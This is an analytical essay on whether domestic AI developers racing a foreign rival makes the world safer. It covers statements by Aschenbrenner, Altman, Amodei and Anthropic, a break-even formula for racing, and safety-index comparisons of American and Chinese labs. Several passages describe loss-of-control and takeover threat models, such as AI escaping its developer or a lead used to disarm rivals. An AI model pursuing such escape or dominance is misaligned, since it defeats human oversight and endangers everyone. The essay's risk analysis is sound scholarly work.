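# The belief that domestic developers will build safer AI than foreign rivals

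## What the argument says and who makes it

Many American officials and AI companies believe the United States should build the most powerful AI systems before China does, even though such systems may be dangerous. They reason that someone will build these systems anyway, and that the world, or at least America, will be safer if a country with more careful developers or a better government builds them first. Supporters of this better-us-than-them argument use it to defend export controls on computer chips, large public spending on AI, and resistance to laws that might slow American companies down.

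Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave one of the plainest statements of the argument in a *Washington Post* article of 25 July 2024, which Ma (2024) quotes at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. He described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies advance an AI that spreads its benefits widely. In the other, authoritarian governments use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. His argument is that one side or the other will build advanced AI, and that people would be better off if the United States and its allies built it.

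A Chinese official could make this argument with the countries swapped, and would have some evidence to cite. As a scholar notes in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), Beijing imposed its first major set of AI regulations in 2021, and its officials have lately called for more oversight while senior figures in Washington urged less. It therefore helps to call the country making the argument the home side and the other country the rival.

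### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of its rival's, usually measured in months. With a six-month lead, the rival's best model today is about as good as the home country's best model was six months ago. Racing means putting speed ahead of safety measures in order to reach more capable AI first. Most speakers have artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in mind as the goal. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence would go well beyond that.

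Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. When alignment fails badly enough, the result is loss of control, meaning the system acts against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Misuse is a different danger, in which the system does what a person wants but that person wants to cause harm, as when a government uses a perfectly aligned model against its own dissidents.

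"Safer" can mean that a developer is careful or that its government has decent values. A careful developer is less likely to lose control of its model, and the model is harder for criminals to abuse. Decent values make the government itself less likely to abuse the model. A country could easily have careful developers without a decent government, or the reverse.

The last term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers expect a small lead to grow into one. They expect AI systems to take over most AI research at some point. Each improvement would then speed up the next, so the leader would pull further ahead. The leader would also use these systems for weapons research, and would eventually be able to disable a rival's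 defences at little cost or risk.

Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. They separate it from an extinction doctrine, whose holders expect similarly fast progress but think humanity will probably lose control of the result. The better-us-than-them argument, at least when it relies on developers being careful, requires that control be difficult but possible. If nobody can control superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it, and if control is easy, careful developers add little and the argument depends only on the government's values.

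### How a shared risk becomes a reason to hurry

The worst outcomes would not stay in the country that caused them. A pathogen that a terrorist designs with a Chinese or American model would infect people in both countries. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is unlikely to stay within one country either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and an event that large would affect more than one country.

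The gains from leading are concentrated much more in the leading country. Its government gets military superiority and most of the power to set rules that others must follow. Profits and tax revenue go mainly to the leading companies and the country that hosts them. A leading country therefore gets most of the gains but bears only part of the danger, which tempts it to take more risk than the rest of the world would want.

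The better-us-than-them argument treats a shared danger as a reason to build AI first rather than to slow down. If the rival will build the technology whatever the home side does, holding back leaves the danger in place and lets the rival take the benefits. If the rival is also more careless, holding back increases the danger for everyone, including the home side. In the American version of the argument, a Chinese accident would kill Americans, so the United States should build the technology before China does.

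The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the self-interested part of this argument as a prisoner's dilemma from game theory. They give each side a score of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each side scores higher by racing, whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this model in order to attack it, but it fairly represents how proponents see their situation.

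The argument depends on the two suppositions. If the home side's restraint would change what the rival does, holding back no longer gives the rival an advantage. Hurrying also creates danger because developers test less, so the home side's extra care has to outweigh the care it gives up by going faster.

### The public record, 2024 to 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, as Lawfare reported. His argument starts from military power. He cites the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He argues that superintelligence would compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give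 an equally lopsided advantage. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because the coalition had already fielded its weapons in large numbers, whereas a country with better AI models would still have to manufacture and test the weapons. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down, but answers that superhuman hacking alone might be enough.

He also fears what a dictator would do at home with such systems. Robotic police that never disobey would remove the risk of a coup or revolt, so a regime could stay in power permanently. He denies that he worries simply because "our values are better". He says he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts democracy because it can experiment and correct its errors.

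Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead can stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems are under control, but it will race through if its lead is only two months. He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because either party could break out of it too easily. He proposes instead that America first make its victory obvious and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules. He never claims that American laboratories are careful, and he thinks their security is so bad that China could easily steal their key methods.

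Altman's article followed seven weeks later. Besides presenting the choice between two futures, he asked for better security, far more data centres and power plants, a policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. Ma also records Altman's warning that the American lead was "far from guaranteed".

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, added a diplomatic strategy to the argument. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by default, since it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both of which help autocrats. He concludes that democracies must work to make AI favour democracy. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures its chip supply, scales up quickly and denies chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. The coalition would use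 military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. If all goes well, the result is an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. Amodei calls the strategy only his current guess and says that it would take extraordinarily wise decisions.

The idea reached Congress the next month. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress on what economic relations with China mean for national security, according to the 19 November cover letter of its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The Commission's first recommendation, as MeriTalk quotes it, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the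 United States to be "the first mover", and that it would do this through government contracts with AI companies.

President Trump's administration made winning the AI race its official policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) quotes the administration as saying that America must win this race just as it won the space race. The comparison leaves out that AI could put many people at risk, while the race to the Moon endangered hardly anyone but the astronauts.

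### The reasoning of Anthropic's "2028" paper

The most developed recent version of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May. It draws on *Machines of Loving Grace* and on a later essay by the company's chief executive, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. It starts from the claim that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, and that those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves. Anthropic wants elected governments to shape those rules.

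Anthropic's main fear is repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited what they could do, and powerful AI might remove that limit. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and argues that frontier AI would make such a system cheaper and more pervasive. It singles out the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only other country with well-funded and highly talented laboratories near the frontier.

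The next argument concerns military power. The company says a government that controls a new model can deploy its abilities militarily within weeks and can also use the model to speed up research on chips, materials and biotechnology. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone in America had an equivalent.

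Anthropic also makes two points about safety. The first is that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The second is that Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety evaluations, that their models comply with more harmful requests in tests, and that they often release models as open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

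In the rest of the paper, Anthropic explains why it thinks the matter is urgent. Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, and America and its allies make the best chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much processing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic puts American models just "several months" ahead, at least, and blames two practices for the small lead. Chinese laboratories smuggle in chips or rent time on them in foreign data centres, and they train their models on the outputs of other developers' models, which is called distillation. If Washington stopped both practices now, Anthropic thinks the lead might grow to 12 to 24 months. Because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, a lead in computing power should compound, and the company thinks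 2026 may be the year to pull far ahead.

Anthropic then sketches two versions of 2028. In the good one, the lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, democracies have time to set norms, and China has reasons to negotiate. In the bad one, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Beijing adopts AI faster across its economy and army, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. To reach the good version, the company asks policymakers to close the gaps in chip controls, punish and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go better when America is far ahead. It objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

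The argument about repression is stronger than the one about safety. Anthropic says that close competition makes developers cut corners, but in its good scenario a small number of laboratories, all of them American, still share the frontier. Even with a two-year lead over China, they would still compete with each other for customers and investors. None of the three requests obliges an American developer to use any of that lead to work on safety. If a gap of a few months counts as close competition, as it does in the bad scenario, the companies that the paper presents as more careful may already be under pressure to skip precautions.

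### Three different claims

Trump put the argument much more briefly on September 21, 2026, when he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" At the time, industry leaders, now including Amodei, were calling for slower development. According to The Conversation, Trump then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

People often treat all these statements as one position, but the speakers make quite different claims about the home side.

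| Date | Speaker | More careful developers | Better values | National advantage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | No, but a lead would allow more care | Yes, as a defence of democratic institutions | No |
| July 2024 | Altman | No | Yes | No |
| October 2024 | Amodei | No | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | No | No | Yes |
| July 2025 | The White House | No | No | Yes |
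| May 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | Trump | No | No | Yes |

Among these sources, only Anthropic says outright that American laboratories have better safety practices than Chinese ones, and Anthropic is one of those American laboratories. The three official statements base their case for winning on security and dominance. That case is coherent, but it gives nobody outside the United States a reason to want an American victory, and China could make the same case for its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also distinguish self-interest from morality. They argue that to show a country *ought* to win, in a sense that counts everyone's welfare, one has to show that its victory would be much better for the world.

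Among the critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security, and a writer in Current Affairs finds Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. The scholar writing in The Conversation agrees with Anthropic that Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, and concludes that America could slow China's AI development if it slowed its own.

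## Separating the premises and calculating what the argument needs

The better-us-than-them argument is easier to judge as a list of premises, because a person can accept some of them and reject others. There are five:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whatever the home side does.
2. If the home side slows down, the rival is more likely to build it first.
3. The home side's developers are less likely than the rival's to cause a catastrophe.
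4. The home side's government would use the resulting power better than the rival's government would.
5. Racing adds less risk than a home win removes.

"Someone will build it anyway" does not prove that slowing down would let a rival win, though people often treat it as proof. A rival that is certain to build the technology eventually may be so far behind that a year's delay by the home side would not change who builds it first. The order might also stay the same if the rival's progress depends on the home side's, as Chinese developers' reliance on distillation suggests.

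The claim about careful developers (the safety premise) and the claim about better government (the values premise) can each support a preference for American laboratories without the other. Someone who thinks American and Chinese laboratories are equally careful can still want America to win because of what the Chinese Communist Party might do with the technology, while someone who trusts neither government can still prefer the more careful laboratories. Anthropic relies on both premises, so it would still have an argument if one of them failed.

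The claim that racing adds less risk than it removes is a comparison, so evidence about Chinese laboratories or the Chinese government alone cannot establish it. Even if the domestic side were safer and better governed in every way, its racing could still do harm by making all developers more dangerous.

### Other ways to divide the argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions. The first is that developers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, fairly soon. The second is that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other country is already racing or probably will start.

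This list includes no premise about careful developers or good government, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are reconstructing an argument from national self-interest. A self-interested country only has to fear losing to want to win, whether or not it is better than its rival. They chose this version as their target because it is easier to defend than the moral version, which has to account for everyone's welfare.

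Their list does include the decisive strategic advantage, which determines how bad it is to come second. A country that loses the race would lose some trade and influence if it can catch up within a year, but it could lose its independence if the winner can disarm everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that only a very large lead would have that effect. A country with AI at level 30 on some imaginary scale might dominate a competitor at level 15, but perhaps not one that is only slightly behind.

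Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the American version differently. It could be true that AI can in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, and that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment. Even then, trying to get it might not be the best American policy once other countries have reacted. Finishing ahead of China would not show that it was, because the winner of an arms race can gain power over its rival and still be worse off than it would have been under some other policy.

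Safety matters in much the same way in the moral and self-interested versions of the argument, because a large enough catastrophe would harm everyone. The versions differ on how much would be lost if a rival won safely. If China did, the United States might lose its position as the leading power, which would be a real loss to Americans. It might be no loss to a Brazilian or an Indonesian, unless China would treat them worse than the United States would. Anyone doing the calculation below therefore has to decide whose losses to count, and cannot switch from the world's losses to America's partway through.

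### Deriving the break-even test

Let p be the chance that the home side builds the technology first, so the chance that the rival does is 1 − p. Let h be the chance of a catastrophe if the home side is first, and f the chance if the rival is first. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, a safe home victory as a loss of 0, and a safe rival victory as a loss of v, where v is between 0 and 1.

If the rival is first, the home side loses 1 with probability f and loses v with the remaining probability. Its expected loss from a rival victory is therefore

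F = f + (1 − f)v

and its expected loss overall, if it does not race, is

ph + (1 − p)F

Now suppose the home side races. Its chance of being first rises to p′, but developers hurry, and the chance of a catastrophe goes up by d whoever wins. The expected loss from a home victory becomes h + d. The expected loss from a rival victory becomes F + d(1 − v). That increase is slightly smaller than d, because some of the new catastrophes replace safe rival victories, which would have cost the home side v anyway. The expected loss with racing is

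p′(h + d) + (1 − p′)[F + d(1 − v)]

Racing pays if this is smaller than the loss without racing. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the test:

(p′ − p)(F − h) > d[p′ + (1 − p′)(1 − v)]

The left side is the gain from racing, calculated as the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better a home victory is than a rival victory. The right side is the loss, calculated as the added risk, d, multiplied by the term in square brackets, which is usually close to 1. Dividing the left side by that term gives the value of d at which racing stops being worthwhile.

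### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose domestic developers have a 70 per cent chance of being first and could raise it to 85 per cent by racing. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if they win and 15 per cent if the foreign rival does.

For someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, v is 0 and a home victory is better by 5 percentage points. Racing makes that victory 15 points more likely, which lowers the risk by 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75 points. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.75 points to the risk. The home side's developers could let their own risk rise from 10 per cent to at most 10.75 per cent, a very small margin for a policy that puts speed ahead of safety.

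Now suppose this person decides that a safe rival victory would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, so that v is 0.2. F rises from 15 to 32 per cent, and the break-even added risk rises to about 3.4 points. If the rival's developers were just as careful as the home side's, the break-even figure would still be about 2.8 points, so most of the case for racing would remain without the safety premise. Even if the rival's developers were the safer ones, with a catastrophe risk of 5 per cent, the figure would be about 2.2 points.

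The safety premise alone can support the argument if the gap is wide. With a rival risk of 40 per cent and v set back to 0, the break-even figure is 4.5 points.

| Risk if home side wins (h) | Risk if rival wins (f) | Cost of a safe rival victory (v) | Home side's chance of being first | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0 | 70% to 85% | 0.75 points |
| 10% | 15% | 0.2 | 70% to 85% | 3.4 points |
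| 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 70% to 85% | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 5% | 0.2 | 70% to 85% | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 40% | 0 | 70% to 85% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 40% | 0.2 | 70% to 85% | 6.5 points |

The formula also gives how much safer the home side would have to be. If v is 0, the required gap is the added risk divided by the gain in the chance of being first. Suppose racing adds 3 percentage points of risk and 15 points to the chance of winning. The rival then has to be 20 points more dangerous, so if the home side's risk is 10 per cent, the rival's must be 30 per cent. If v is 0.2, a rival risk of just under 12 per cent is enough. An American who wants to race because Chinese laboratories are careless therefore has to prove a very large difference between laboratories, but hardly any difference is needed if the reason is what the Chinese government would do with the technology.

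Some AI researchers consider a risk of around 10 per cent realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when a racing state wins. It cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent likelihood of outcomes that bad. These are opinions about AI in general, though, and the test depends much more on the difference between two countries' risks than on the level of either.

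### How bad would a safe rival victory be?

A lot depends on v, which is hard to think about. Setting it at 0.2 means being indifferent between a safe rival victory and a gamble with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of a safe home victory. Some people who are very worried about China would refuse that gamble once they pictured the catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues use a scale that may be more intuitive. They give a safe win a value of 1, a safe loss a value of 1 − W, and a catastrophe a value of −C. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is 1 + C worse than a safe win, and a safe loss is W worse, so v equals W divided by 1 + C. A v of 0.2 fits someone who believes that the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning is good. If the catastrophe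 were 99 times as bad, v would be 0.01 and the break-even figure in the main example would be about 0.9 points, so the values premise would add almost nothing.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be much worse than an adversary's decisive strategic advantage, which is a reason to set v low. But their definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 million deaths, and humanity could recover from an event of that size, while it might never recover from the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears. Someone can reasonably choose a higher v when measuring it against a recoverable disaster than against extinction, as long as h and f refer to the same disaster.

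*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about where high values of v can lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The formula also gives a double-digit break-even added risk when v is high. In the main example, it passes 10 points once v reaches about 0.65 and is almost 16 points when v is 1, meaning that a safe rival victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

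The test also favors the home side because it assigns no loss to a safe home victory. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. If this risk gives a safe home victory an expected loss of 0.05, a quarter of the loss from a safe rival victory, the break-even figure falls from 3.4 points to 2.8. That is about as much as it fell when the rival's developers became equally careful.

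### What the home side would do instead

The gain from racing depends on the alternative, and advocates of racing often pick the most extreme one, in which the home side stops work completely while the rival carries on. The home side's chance of being first might then fall to zero, and racing would raise it from 0 to 85 per cent. With v at 0.2 and the original risks of 10 and 15 per cent, the break-even figure would be about 19 points, so almost any amount of haste would be better than stopping alone.

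Few people propose that. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss stopping AI progress want a mutual pause. Even Pause AI, which the post calls the most extreme organisation of this kind, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would sign. The test above does not apply to a treaty that both sides keep, because neither gets there first.

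The same post estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race with China by "maybe 1-2%". This is not an estimate of p, but if rejecting those demands raised the home side's chance of being first by 2 points, from 70 to 72 per cent, the break-even added risk would be about half a point with v at 0.2 and a tenth of a point with v at 0. So an argument that is strong against a unilateral halt can be very weak against a law requiring safety tests.

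How a country gets ahead also affects the risk. By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a country that races prioritizes both avoiding anything that might slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors. Avoiding rules at home is likely to increase risk directly, but denying chips to a rival can raise the home side's chance of being first without making its developers any less careful. This may be why Amodei, who says he is still concerned about the idea of a race, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that this concern and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed". Whether chip controls add so little risk depends on how the rival responds.

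### Using a lead to buy time

"Our win would be safer" is a different claim from "our lead would give us time to make AI safe". The second, which is Aschenbrenner's, requires American developers to stop and use that time, but they need not be more careful than Chinese developers at the start.

The test can account for the home side using its lead to reduce its own catastrophe risk by an amount g, which increases the gain from racing by p′g. In the version of the example where v is 0, a reduction of 3 points would raise the break-even figure from 0.75 points to 3.3. Stopping to do safety work also lets the rival catch up, so the home side's chance of being first might fall from 85 per cent to 80. The break-even figure would then be 2.9 points, still nearly four times the original. But if the home side uses its lead to build the next model sooner, g is zero and the figure remains 0.75.

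Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would use a lead in AI to improve safety. They observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Racing may also make it harder for a developer to stop when its AI is becoming unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, meaning the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the most capable AI it has built so far. Safety research extends the range and warns the developer when the frontier is about to pass it. The warning is useful only if the developer can then hold back, and competitive pressure makes that harder. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before it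 is replaced.

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that slower progress in AI would also slow progress in alignment, an argument Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and those models may soon do much of the research themselves. If that is right, a month of safety work is worth more late in the process than early on. This supports Aschenbrenner's plan to save the lead for the intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. But it does not show that a country has to race to have a useful lead. If American models are already several months ahead, American developers could use some of those months for safety work without first trying to get further ahead.

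### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that only one side ever builds the technology. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limits of their model, since a country that loses the race may carry on and build its own superintelligence. If both sides build it, and the original risks of 10 and 15 per cent are independent, the chance that both do so safely is 0.9 times 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, whichever side goes first. Being first makes the world safer only if the winner can then stop the rival from building dangerous AI or help it build more safely.

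Stopping the rival would be difficult. Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on America either intimidating Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarming and overthrowing the Chinese regime without unacceptable losses. Mateusz doubts that the United States would use force even with a large advantage, since it did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Helping the rival would be easier. The winner could share its safety methods, but after a race for dominance it might be reluctant to share anything, and the loser might not trust the methods it received.

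There are also more than two competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many groups can build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome, and it may belong to neither the home side nor the rival. Treating the home side as one careful decision-maker also overlooks the risk from competition between its own companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AGI and finds that above a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

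Racing might also cause a war before anyone has won. Rendall and colleagues suggest that this could happen if governments hand more military decisions to AI, misjudge who is stronger because AI capabilities are hard to count, or attack because they fear that a rival is about to become unbeatable. They also see reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war, since both have nuclear weapons and many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But even a small increase in the risk of war would matter. If racing made a war 1 percentage point more likely, and the war would be half as bad as a catastrophe, the expected harm would equal that of a half-point increase in the risk of catastrophe. That is two-thirds of the 0.75 points available in the example where v is 0.

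The formula also leaves out a reason to hurry, because it treats a safe victory as equally good whenever it comes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that aligned AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and that people would benefit from having these things sooner. Someone who expects enormous benefits would accept some extra risk to get them earlier. But this reason applies even to a country with no rivals, so it doesn't show that one country's developers are better than another's.

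The most serious limitation is that p, h and f all depend on how the rival responds. A Chinese planner could run the same test with the roles reversed, starting from a 30 per cent chance of being first and hoping to reach 45. If the planner believed that Chinese developers had a 10 per cent risk and American developers 15, and set v at 0.2, the break-even added risk would be about 3.7 points. Both governments could then decide to race, although they could not both be right about whose developers were safer. If their efforts cancelled out, the chances of being first would return to 70 per cent for the United States and 30 for China, but both would face the added risk.

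The result is different if the rival was going to race anyway. Holding back might then have left the home side with a 55 per cent chance, and racing would restore it to 70, a gain of 15 points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever the country does. They think no real opponent is that certain, and that holding back makes an opponent substantially less likely to race.

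## Comparing developers' safety practices

Nobody can measure h and f, the risks of catastrophe if a home developer wins and if a rival wins. People who claim that American developers are safer therefore base the claim on whether the companies test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, let outsiders check the work, and promise to stop if a test goes badly.

A fair comparison requires asking the same questions of developers in both countries, distinguishing their written promises from the work they have done, and checking what happened to those promises once they became hard to keep.

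### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published rules about which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes what a good one would contain, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer identifies the risks its models could pose, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how each could lead to harm. It then states how much risk it will accept and turns that limit into if-then rules. For instance, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have safeguards of a stated strength in place, or stop developing or releasing the model until it does. The safeguards include security against theft of the model, filters and monitoring against misuse, and evidence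 that the model itself is safe. The framework also names who makes these decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria that they derived from this ideal. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The other American companies were Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and Nvidia (16 each) and Magic (11). The nine American companies averaged about 21 per cent. The other three were G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24), Naver of South Korea (10) and Cohere of Canada (8). Most of these companies could do far better by adopting practices their peers already use, since a developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54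 per cent.

No Chinese developer is on the list. All twelve companies on it had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework. Six other signatories made the same promise and had not kept it. Three of the six are Chinese: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

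The difference between nine American frameworks and no Chinese ones is real, but having a framework doesn't guarantee safe practice. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments existed, not whether they were any good, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. Companies also break their commitments. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. G42's third place also calls for caution. The company is not at the frontier, so its promises may constrain it little, and SaferAI, which carried out the study, helped write G42's framework.

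The frameworks are also weakest where the stakes are highest. For measures against loss of control, the median score was 6 per cent.

### Nine companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers far more than frameworks and includes Chinese companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its chair is Max Tegmark, the physicist who attacked the entente strategy. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on five American companies, three Chinese ones and Mistral, which is French. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, so it counts as American here.

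The evidence consists of 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. The current harms domain covers safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and governance and accountability includes whistleblower protection. The other two domains are safety frameworks and information sharing.

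Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded the domains in their own field against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. A score of 4 is an A, 2 is a C, and anything below 0.7 is an F. The winter scores in the table come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

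| Company | Country | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer grade | Existential safety, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
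| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of slightly more than one letter grade. The American lead comes mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which together average 2.32. Meta and xAI average 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese average, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The best and worst American companies are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the countries, while the three Chinese companies are within 0.41 points of each other.

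No company in the index got better than a C+, which supports the institute's conclusion that inadequate safety is "a global problem". The institute adds that it is "not a regional one", and notes that one company each from America, China and Europe failed. But those failures are weak evidence that the regions are alike, since they represent one of five American companies, one of three Chinese companies and the only European one. xAI, the American company that failed, also missed a D- by just 0.05 points. On this evidence, American developers are not safe enough, though the leading ones are more careful than Chinese developers.

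The American average was also higher in the winter edition, at 1.87 compared with 1.04 for the Chinese companies, but the gap has since grown from 0.83 to 1.04 points. The top three companies' scores barely changed, while xAI's fell by 0.52 points and DeepSeek's by 0.55. The change in reviewers may explain some of this, because two of the eight winter experts left and a new one joined. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use. In December, the five companies below the top three, two American and three Chinese, scored within 0.2 points of each other, so nationality made almost no difference among them.

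### Careful companies or talkative ones?

A company that tests thoroughly in secret can get the same grade as one that does no tests. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. Separating the domains shows more clearly how much this affects the comparison between countries. The averages below are rough because they convert the summer letter grades back into numbers and count every F as zero.

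| Domain | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 |
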